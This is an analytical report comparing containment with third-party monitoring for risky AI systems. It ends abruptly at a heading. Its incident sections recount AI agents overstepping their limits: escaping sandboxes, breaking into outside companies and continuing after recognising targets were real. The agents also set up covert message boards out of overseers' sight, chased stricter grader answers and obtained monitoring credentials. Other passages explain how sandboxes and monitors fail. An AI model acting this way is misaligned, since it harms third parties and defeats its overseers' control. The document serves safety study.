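# Choosing Between Containment and Third-Party Monitoring for a Risky AI System

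## What containment and third-party monitoring are

An AI company has trained a model with strong hacking skills. The company has no plans to sell the model yet, but wants to use it internally for two months to look for weaknesses in its own software and help its engineers with research. The model could do serious damage if it got onto the internet and broke into somebody else's computers. Containment means restricting what the model can reach. Third-party monitoring means giving the model more freedom while an outside body watches it and raises the alarm or steps in if something goes wrong. The company can use either, both, or neither.

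A developer that keeps its model in-house still has to choose between containment and third-party monitoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to the public. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the incident in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* to argue for more outside scrutiny.

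### Containment

Containment means placing external limits on what an AI system can reach or affect, regardless of what the system is trying to do. Unplugging its network cable is one example. Training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't containment, because it changes what the model tends to do, though *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) counts such training as a form of control.

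The usual technical form of containment is a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a system runs without access to real outside systems. AI agents are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical limits for them: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless somebody explicitly grants them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Each agent gets its own virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), and a second virtual machine handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic, so the agent never deals with the outside world directly. In a sandbox, the company's hacking model could attack copies of the company's software without affecting anything else, provided the sandbox held.

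(Regulators use the same word for schemes in which firms try out products under an authority's supervision. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two. A regulatory sandbox need not confine anything.)

Containment can also be physical. An air gap physically separates a computer from every outside network. The company puts the model on machines in a locked room, and staff carry the results out.

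Organisational containment consists of rules about what staff may do with the model. The company might let only a dozen named engineers start the model, and require a second engineer's approval before anyone gives it a password. Such rules limit what the model can reach, much as a firewall does, but they work only if staff follow them, even under deadline pressure.

All of this assumes that the system cannot change its own limits. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) makes this a design requirement: network restrictions should sit outside the computers the agent controls, and the logs and shutdown mechanism should run on infrastructure the agent cannot access.

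### Third-party monitoring

Third-party monitoring is observation of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, by a body that the developer does not control. A monitor who watches the system reads records of its activity to see which machines it contacted, what it tried to open, and whether it looked for passwords it didn't need. A monitor who watches the developer checks whether the sandbox is closed, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether managers have quietly loosened the rules because a project was running late.

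Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer's premises or systems for an agreed period. The first two pilots fall on opposite sides of the distinction above. At Anthropic, the research organisation METR tested the company's own monitoring of its agents. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents themselves behaved in the Hugging Face incident.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They include practices because, they argue, risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and company governance. An auditor would therefore be wrong to judge a company by testing one model in isolation. In the two-month case, a good test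 score for the model wouldn't show who holds the password to the sandbox.

When a developer observes its own system, that is internal monitoring, not third-party monitoring. It may be very good, because the developer has the staff and access to look at everything at once. Charnock and colleagues put internal monitoring first among the things that outside evaluators should examine. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone escalates and reviews the flags. An outside body could therefore do useful work by checking the developer's monitoring, without ever looking at the model itself. Without that check, everyone outside the company has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "checking their own homework", and they think third parties are right to be sceptical of it, given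 its record in other industries.

Monitoring is also separate from enforcement, the power to make a developer stop, change course or pay, though the word "oversight" suggests both. An evaluator can work in the developer's building with full access to the logs and still be unable to stop anything. Charnock and colleagues list where an evaluator's concerns might go: nowhere in particular, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board of directors, or to a government body. Most of these routes end inside the company. If the monitor in the two-month case found in week three that the model was probing outside servers, it could write to the head of safety, but would then have to wait unless a contract or a law gave it more power.

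### Prevention, detection, response and deterrence

A safeguard can help in four ways. Prevention stops a harmful act before it takes effect. Detection reveals that a harmful act has begun or has already happened. Response stops the act and repairs the damage. Deterrence makes someone less inclined to cause or permit harm because they expect to be found out and face consequences.

Containment mostly prevents harm, while monitoring mostly detects it. Whether detection leads to a response or deterrence depends on who receives the report and what they can do with it. Manheim and Homewood make nearly the same distinction between control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which often focuses on detection, remedy or incentives. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm still depends on some form of control. For example, a monitor who spots an intrusion in progress must be able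 to cut the connection or reach someone who can.

Deterrence works most clearly on the developer, which has money and a reputation to lose. Whether it works on an AI system depends on the system's goals, and nobody is sure what a risky system's goals are.

Time matters much more to monitoring than to containment. A harmful act can continue for the detection delay plus the response time. The detection delay is the time from the start of the act until someone able to respond learns of it, and the response time runs from then until the act stops. Suppose the outside monitor reads the model's logs once every morning and the company needs two hours to shut the model down. An intrusion that begins just after the morning reading can then run for 26 hours, even if the monitor recognises it at the next reading. These delays don't matter if a sandbox holds, because the act never reaches its target.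 If the sandbox fails and no one is watching, the detection delay has no upper limit.

Some devices can be either containment or monitoring. A filter is containment if it automatically blocks a forbidden connection, and monitoring if it lets the connection through and alerts somebody. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector, which a manager can describe either as one system with a built-in control or as an automated line under outside oversight. They hold that the choice of description has practical consequences. In the case of an AI system, a developer that counts its alerts as containment will think it has prevented actions when it has only arranged to be notified of them.

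### Distrust of the system and distrust of the developer

Containment is an older idea than modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing back to its owner. Lampson observed that leaks are harder to notice than poor performance, which shows up in wrong results, because a leak generally leaves no sign. Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but he judged that rule "quite impractical". A program needs the supervisor, the software that runs the rest of the machine, and even innocuous requests to the supervisor can carry information out, so the customer has to trust it. Four decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how to control machines much more intelligent than people in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence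 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his two families of methods: capability control, which limits what an AI can do and includes "boxing" it, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Bostrom regards capability control as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals that people intend it to have. *Superintelligence 20*, a later guide in the same series, summarises capability control as a short-term measure and says that people will at some point want to select the AI's motivations. One reason, according to the earlier guide, is that a boxed AI may fall behind an unboxed one built by somebody less careful.

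Lampson's customer could decide whether to trust the supervisor before handing over any data. The people an escaped hacking model might harm can't choose whether to rely on the developer that runs the sandbox, so they have to worry both about what the model might do and about whether the developer runs the sandbox well.

Bostrom's book divides the control problem in the same way. One part is the familiar difficulty a sponsor has in ensuring that the people it hires to build something act in its interest. The other is the developer's difficulty with the AI it has built. Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. Kolt (2026) applies the theory to AI agents and finds the usual problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty, as well as limits to the conventional remedies. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, divide the alignment problem by whose goals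 count, and distinguish direct goals from social ones, since a model could do exactly what its developer wants and still be bad for everyone else.

The hypothesis is that containment addresses distrust of the system, while third-party monitoring also addresses distrust of the developer. In the two-month case, the claim about containment is fairly clear. A sound sandbox protects outsiders from the model even if the model is as bad as anyone fears. It does not protect them from the company, which controls the sandbox and could open it in week five. An outside monitor with good access might notice if it did.

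As of 2026, third-party monitoring can reduce the trust that outsiders must place in a developer, but a developer determined to mislead its auditors could still do so. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and they recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is technically and organisationally feasible yet. Containment could also constrain the developer if an outside body held the key to the sandbox, though that body would then have a power of enforcement.

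The table sets out what people outside the company must take on trust under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | The two-month case | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The model works on the company's ordinary network, and only the company watches it | That the model behaves well, and that the company would notice and admit it if not |
| Containment alone | The model works in a sandbox that the company built and runs | That the sandbox holds, and that the company keeps it closed |
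| Third-party monitoring alone | The model works on the ordinary network, and an outside body watches the model and the company | That the monitor sees enough, and that someone can stop the model before it does grave harm |
| Both | The model works in a sandbox, and an outside body watches the model, the sandbox and the company | That one event will not defeat both safeguards, and that someone acts on what the monitor reports |

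Any of the four rows could include internal monitoring. It would make a bad outcome less likely, but outsiders would still have to trust the company.

The appeal of the last row depends largely on the two safeguards failing independently. If they did, and each failed one time in ten, both would fail together one time in a hundred. But a single event could defeat both safeguards, which is called a common-cause failure. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal their actions. If the outside monitor in the two-month case reads only logs that the company's own machines produce, a model that gets out of the sandbox and into those machines could defeat the monitor too, and the chance of both safeguards failing would be much closer to one in ten.

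## How containment is built and what it costs

The company in the two-month case can put several barriers between its hacking model and everyone else's computers. The barriers stop different things, and each could be taken down by someone at the company.

### The layers

The innermost barrier is isolated computing, a sandbox or virtual machine that keeps the model's code away from the host computer and other work on it. The engineers who administer the host can loosen this barrier or switch it off. It also works only if the isolating software has no flaw the model can exploit, which was doubtful even a decade ago. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports a search of a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing and virtualisation products. Every major product checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous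 two years.

Models have since become good at finding such flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox in expert-led tests. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. A developer therefore needs to know whether its particular model can escape the particular sandbox holding it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to test this before they start their work. They should have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, they run this test inside a second sandbox.

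Network limits stop the model from reaching machines outside the sandbox. A firewall can block all outbound traffic except to approved addresses, and Anthropic has made this blocking the default on its computing clusters. Network administrators can add exceptions and may leave one open by mistake. The company must also know every way out, including those through services the sandbox shares with other systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. An air gap removes the need for firewall rules, but Babcock and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect the systems inside it. The model could still falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring or alter the hardware it runs on.

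Restricting a model's credentials and tools limits what it can do once it reaches a system. Anyone who hands out passwords or connects new tools can undo this, and that person may well be the engineer who is using the agent and wants it to finish the job. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Anthropic also wants evaluators to keep the key to the model's own interface outside the sandbox, where the model can't take it. This layer can fail when tools that are harmless separately are harmful together. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information, but the agent can send the same information out through the browser, which nobody filters.

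None of this helps if somebody steals the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without limits. Guarded premises, encryption and a short list of people with access make copying harder. The people on the list could get round these protections, so the company assumes that they are honest and that nobody has taken over their accounts.

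RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that these levels concern theft from a laboratory, not whether an agent's sandbox holds. A company could therefore do well on RAND's scale while its model attacked outsiders from the company's own machines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company's current protections, labelled ASL-3, are meant to keep weights safe from most attackers, though Anthropic won't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of its data centres. By then it had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

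Organisational limits govern who may change the other layers. Two-person approval, which the company might already require for passwords, can also cover changes to the network. Separation of duties means that the person who wants the model to have more access doesn't decide whether to grant it. Both rules guard against one person's mistake or bad judgement, but they work only if the second person reviews the request, and senior managers can waive them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes tiers of access to internal models according to need, along with a board and a team to supervise internal use. Developers can also stop their staff from using a model. OpenAI did so after a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions, and later restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

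Human review depends on the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic found that its staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company is now building technical controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, so that preventing this doesn't depend on people remembering a rule.

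### Asking the model and stopping it

Anthropic recommends including prompt instructions such as "You should not access the internet", but they don't block access if the model ignores them. Anthropic prefers that wording to "You do not have internet access" because the second statement was false in its July incidents and may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real.

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scheme for comparing sandboxes, grades the strength of a limit from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means no enforcement. At grade 1 the limit is cooperative, so the program inside can ignore it. At grade 2 software enforces the limit and the program can't bypass it from inside, though an operator can reconfigure it. At grade 3 the core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in force. At grade 4 the thing to be protected is absent from the sandbox,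 as when there is no network device or the password is stored on another machine. The taxonomy includes scores for 26 products, but according to TechRadar nearly all the scores are based on the products' documentation, not hands-on tests.

These grades describe how hard the limit is for the model to cross. They are much less informative about how hard it is for staff to get around. An administrator who can't edit a grade-3 limit can still start a new sandbox without it, or put back a network device that somebody removed.

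### The case for containment

The best argument for containment is that the developer doesn't have to understand the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares containment to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when the operators lose control, and to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of the cause. Methods that work on the model itself depend on facts about the model that nobody can yet verify. The paper cites experiments in which hidden bad behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer.

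A month after disclosing its incidents, Anthropic still hadn't established how far its models had realised they were on the real internet. A sealed test environment would have protected the companies they broke into, whatever the models had realised.

But the developer must still estimate what the model can break, even if it ignores the model's goals, because a sandbox that contains a model with mediocre hacking skills may not contain a more skilled one. Moon and Varshney try to remove the need for even this estimate in one component.

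The component they verified is the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately small agentic framework. An agentic framework is the software that turns a model's output into actions, and the dispatch loop receives each action the model selects and either executes or rejects it. The loop accepts four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and run for at most a fixed number of steps.

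The proof makes no assumption about the model except that it returns one of the four kinds of action. It can return any of them, in any order, for any reason. Moon and Varshney then compare two machines: an abstract specification M, and a model I of how the real loop operates. At each step a machine in state s receives an action a, emits an event e (a file read, say, or nothing at all if it refuses) and moves to a new state s′. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is allowed. They prove that M obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and then three facts about the pair:

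1. M and I start in matching states.
2. If they are in matching states and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action that emits a matching event and leaves the two in matching states again.
3. If M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's matching step satisfies I's policy.

The result follows by induction. The machines match at the start, so I's first step has a matching step in M. That step obeys the policy, so I's step does too. The machines still match afterward, so the same argument applies to each later step. The proof covers any sequence of actions, so a more capable model can't break the policy by choosing its actions more cleverly. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. The checker took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. They believe this is the first such verification of an agentic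 framework.

The guarantee holds in the real world only if all of the agent's effects pass through the loop. Moon and Varshney assume this condition, which they call effect exclusivity. The theorem doesn't cover a direct network connection, an operating system bug or a hardware fault, so they recommend putting an ordinary sandbox underneath. The user must also trust the policy, Dafny itself, and the small pieces of code that connect the model to the loop. No proof connects I to the running program's timing or its handling of simultaneous events.

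A policy can also be empty without anybody noticing. Language models wrote the specifications from a template of things to protect, which did not fit one of the two test programs. When the model was given that program's code, it left the ill-fitting entry blank. A rule that every file on a list must be in the right folder is always true if the list is empty, so Dafny accepted the proof. The specification also passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications. They found the problem by comparing this specification with one written without access to the code.

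The proof is more useful when the agent is allowed to do less. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if one of the permitted actions is to run any command on the computer, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on those commands. The hacking model in the two-month case would need a tool that can run any command. The company would learn almost nothing by proving that the model used only approved tools, because that tool could do anything the sandbox allowed.

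### Rice's theorem and imperfect monitors

McCann, a researcher at the software vendor Mashin, argues that no behavioural monitor can offer a comparable guarantee. His argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

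No checker can always determine whether a program will ever send a forbidden message. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program P that sends no messages ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs P and then sends the forbidden message, and use the checker on that. The new program sends the message exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it finishes.

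Agents write and run code in general-purpose programming languages, and whether that code complies with a policy depends on what it does. McCann concludes that any monitor judging compliance must miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or both. He would instead let programs run any computation but allow them to affect the world only by submitting a structured request. A gate then checks that the request carries the right permission. The gate can always reach an answer because it doesn't have to analyse the program, only read the request.

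The theorem is sound, but it shows less about monitors than McCann suggests. It proves that no procedure can be right about every possible program. It doesn't give the error rate of a particular monitor watching a particular model, which could be one in three or one in a billion. A monitor could also block everything it couldn't confirm was safe. In principle it would then miss nothing but would raise false alarms, which a company might accept for two months. McCann grants that layers of behavioural safeguards can be safe enough for many uses, and that a restricted programming language can make the question decidable.

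McCann counts a monitor as a boundary if it can block an action before it happens, much as a filter that blocks connections counts as containment. Anthropic's new classifier qualifies because it blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment before they run, but it still makes mistakes, as a monitor does.

McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of n actions goes unseen is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. But most unseen actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, and harmful actions were no more likely than others to go unseen, the chance of an unseen harmful action among 1,000 would be about 0.1%. This estimate would not hold for a model trying to avoid notice, since it would look for the uncovered 1%. McCann's calculation treats the actions as independent, so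 it overstates the risk from an ordinary model and possibly understates the risk from a scheming one.

The gate enforces whatever policy people give it, even a bad one, as McCann acknowledges. Suppose the company lets the hacking model submit patches for the company's software. The gate can confirm that the model has permission to submit a patch, but it can't reliably determine whether the patch contains a hidden weakness. That depends on what the program does, so Rice's theorem applies again and somebody still has to read the patch.

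### What restriction costs

A model that can't affect anything is safe but useless. The company wants its hacking model to report weaknesses, so the reports have to leave containment, and one could include a harmful "fix" that an engineer installs. Accepting only yes-or-no answers would close most of this route, but it would also remove most of the model's value, because engineers would learn that a flaw exists without learning where to look for it.

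Restricting a system's inputs also has drawbacks. Babcock and colleagues suggest keeping a system ignorant of its overseers and surroundings, since such knowledge could help it escape, but they admit that this conflicts with teaching it what people value. Excessive limits can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to stop. Anthropic warns evaluators that agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

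Running the checks takes little time. McCann measured a median of 0.23 milliseconds for an operation that passed through his gate and 0.24 for one that bypassed it. Rebuilding takes more work, as he says that most existing agent frameworks would need a new architecture before they could work this way.

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by cost in 2017:

- Light containment is simple and convenient enough for researchers who don't expect their system to be dangerous. It includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.
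- Medium containment adds modest costs but keeps the total within the same order of magnitude. Examples are specialised hardware and real-time outside supervision, tested with drills.
- Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligent system. The developer might allow only a few yes-or-no answers, or put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible.

They expected competition to make heavy containment impractical. They also worried that researchers would tolerate a restriction for a while and then break something important to get around it. A strict sandbox that engineers routinely bypass could easily be worse than a looser one they don't bypass.

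Much of what developers added in 2026 used light containment techniques, but fitting these to research already under way was expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for the new controls. It put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run those models), but gave no such figure for isolation.

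Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Containment accounts for only part of this effort, because the company would have needed some of the work anyway to protect against human hackers.

Developers' safety frameworks now tie such measures to what a model can do. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that the developer first decides how much risk is tolerable. Each level of dangerous capability then has a minimum standard that containment and other mitigations must meet. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few mitigations for the gravest risks, so in practice they can vary only the model's capability. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer has to hold the model back.

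OpenAI did this with Astra. Its Preparedness Framework sets a Critical threshold for cyber capability, which a model meets if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In August 2026 it listed these safeguards as isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, encryption and better protection of weights, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the requirements. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, when, according to OpenAI, the new requirements were in place. OpenAI's written commitments on internal use are narrower in places. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but applies to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model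 circumvents oversight.

Air gaps come closer to heavy containment, and developers have been slower to adopt them. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of air-gapped working, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it did not report the size of the reduction. The prototypes lacked the physical security that a real version would need. Anthropic planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

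## How containment failed in the AI tests of 2026

Much of the evidence on how containment fails comes from tests that companies and governments ran in 2026 to measure how well AI models can hack. In a typical test, called capture-the-flag, the tester hides secret information on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. To see the model's full ability, the tester switches off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, which leaves the sandbox as nearly the only safeguard.

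The sandboxes failed for different reasons. At OpenAI, agents broke out of a sandbox that the company had tried to seal. At Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers, the sandbox was open by mistake. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, staff had deliberately left the internet connection on.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

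OpenAI wanted many of its agents to be able to install software without having the run of the internet. It gave them access to Artifactory, a service for storing software packages. The service ran inside OpenAI's research environment and could reach the internet to download packages, and many agents used the same login for it. So agents that had no direct connection to the internet, or to each other, could all reach one service that was connected to the outside world. OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report on the incident:

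- May 12: During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.
- May 26: Agents got onto the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
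- June 26: Agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym took administrator control of the service.
- June 27: A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and get around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- July 5: After the agents' traffic had knocked the service out, responders discovered the takeover, opened a security incident and took the service offline.
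- July 7: The hacking evaluations resumed with a rebuilt service.
- July 8: Agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 19: An OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's own systems.
- July 20: OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It said so publicly the next day.

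Hugging Face had found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported detecting the intrusion earlier that week and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gone from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. If the monitor in the two-month case read the logs once every morning, all of that could happen between two readings.

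The agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to ExploitGym, though nobody had asked them to. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they kept going because they had read online about a stricter grader. OpenAI wasn't using that grader, so the attack did not raise their scores.

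### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

People at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

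Part of the problem was that the people who saw the warning signs weren't making the decisions. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call responders identified it again on June 27. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand how much the agents' messages mattered.

The June 27 alert reached people who could have had the run stopped, but they advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't explain why. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so a responder who traces an alert to one may well feel reassured.

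On July 5 the responders treated the takeover as a security fault. They blocked the route they knew about, withdrew the shared login and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. But the rebuilt service could still reach the internet, and the agents found another way to use it within about a day of the tests resuming. The rebuild also didn't change the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack. That model had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to communicate.

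OpenAI was also using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. The company says, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, which didn't happen after the June alert. OpenAI has since reversed the default, and staff are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

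Even on July 19, responders were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring. If they had, this would have been a common-cause failure of containment and monitoring. OpenAI also didn't know everywhere the model was running. It recorded the whole model family as shut down by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

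Outsiders must rely largely on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which excludes the late-May sighting, the June alert and the decision to let the run continue.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

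OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic began checking on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, models had broken into three organisations' real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April.

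Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The models had no boundary to break through, and they used only basic hacking methods once they were outside the test environment.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In each run, it recognised that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research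 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic says it would take more testing to tell whether newer models behave better. The research model was the newest of the three, but the models faced different scenarios, and nobody had designed the comparison as an experiment.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It thought that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

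Anthropic's internal review of 141,006 runs also missed a case. SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a hacking evaluation. The review had left out a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August because it was compiling material for METR, the outside body that was to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic gave the same general explanation in the assessment it published on September 9, saying the models were wrong about their surroundings because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. By then the company had widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the wider search found no further cases. SecurityWeek reports only that it found none of comparable or greater severity, so it may have found less serious ones.

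### How Irregular became a shared weak point

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company. They normally check that such names aren't in use, but they missed that this one matched a little-known real domain. Irregular had given the models the addresses of the simulated targets, and in most runs they stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, they targeted the real site, which they could reach because the environment was connected to the internet.

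Three rival developers had each relied on the same outside firm, Irregular, to keep their models contained, so one mistake by Irregular could undo the containment of all three. This is also a common-cause failure. The developers had separate models, staff and security teams, so someone counting safeguards across the industry might have treated their tests as independent. The people whose systems the models attacked also depended on Irregular, though they had probably never heard of it.

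The fault also came to light only because of another company's incident. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic's review. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a break-in by OpenAI's own models, according to OpenAI's notice on third-party tests (OpenAI, 2026). This break-in was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had by then been investigating for more than a week. The Record reported in August that Meta had become the latest company to confirm Irregular's involvement.

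A specialist contractor can offer more varied tests than a developer could build alone, and when it finds a fault, it can fix it for every customer. Irregular says it has done so here. It also argues that some tests need a controlled internet connection to be realistic, because real attackers have internet access. But its customers expected a closed environment, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access.

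Irregular's logs were hard to monitor because they were full of attacks the model was supposed to make, and ordinary security tools flagged legitimate and forbidden attacks alike. The firm says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. Irregular often had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A simpler check, which wouldn't have required reading the logs, would have been to test whether the environment could reach the internet before putting a model in it.

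The companies' accounts don't quite agree. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, and its spokesperson told The Record that the three developers' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Anthropic says that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Both could be right if the common fault was the open connection and only one scenario had the unlucky name, in which case a better name would have prevented only some of the break-ins. The total number of incidents is also unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not specify it.

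Google's position is less clear than Meta's. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer. Google may therefore have depended on the same contractor, but the listing isn't evidence that a Google model broke into anything.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

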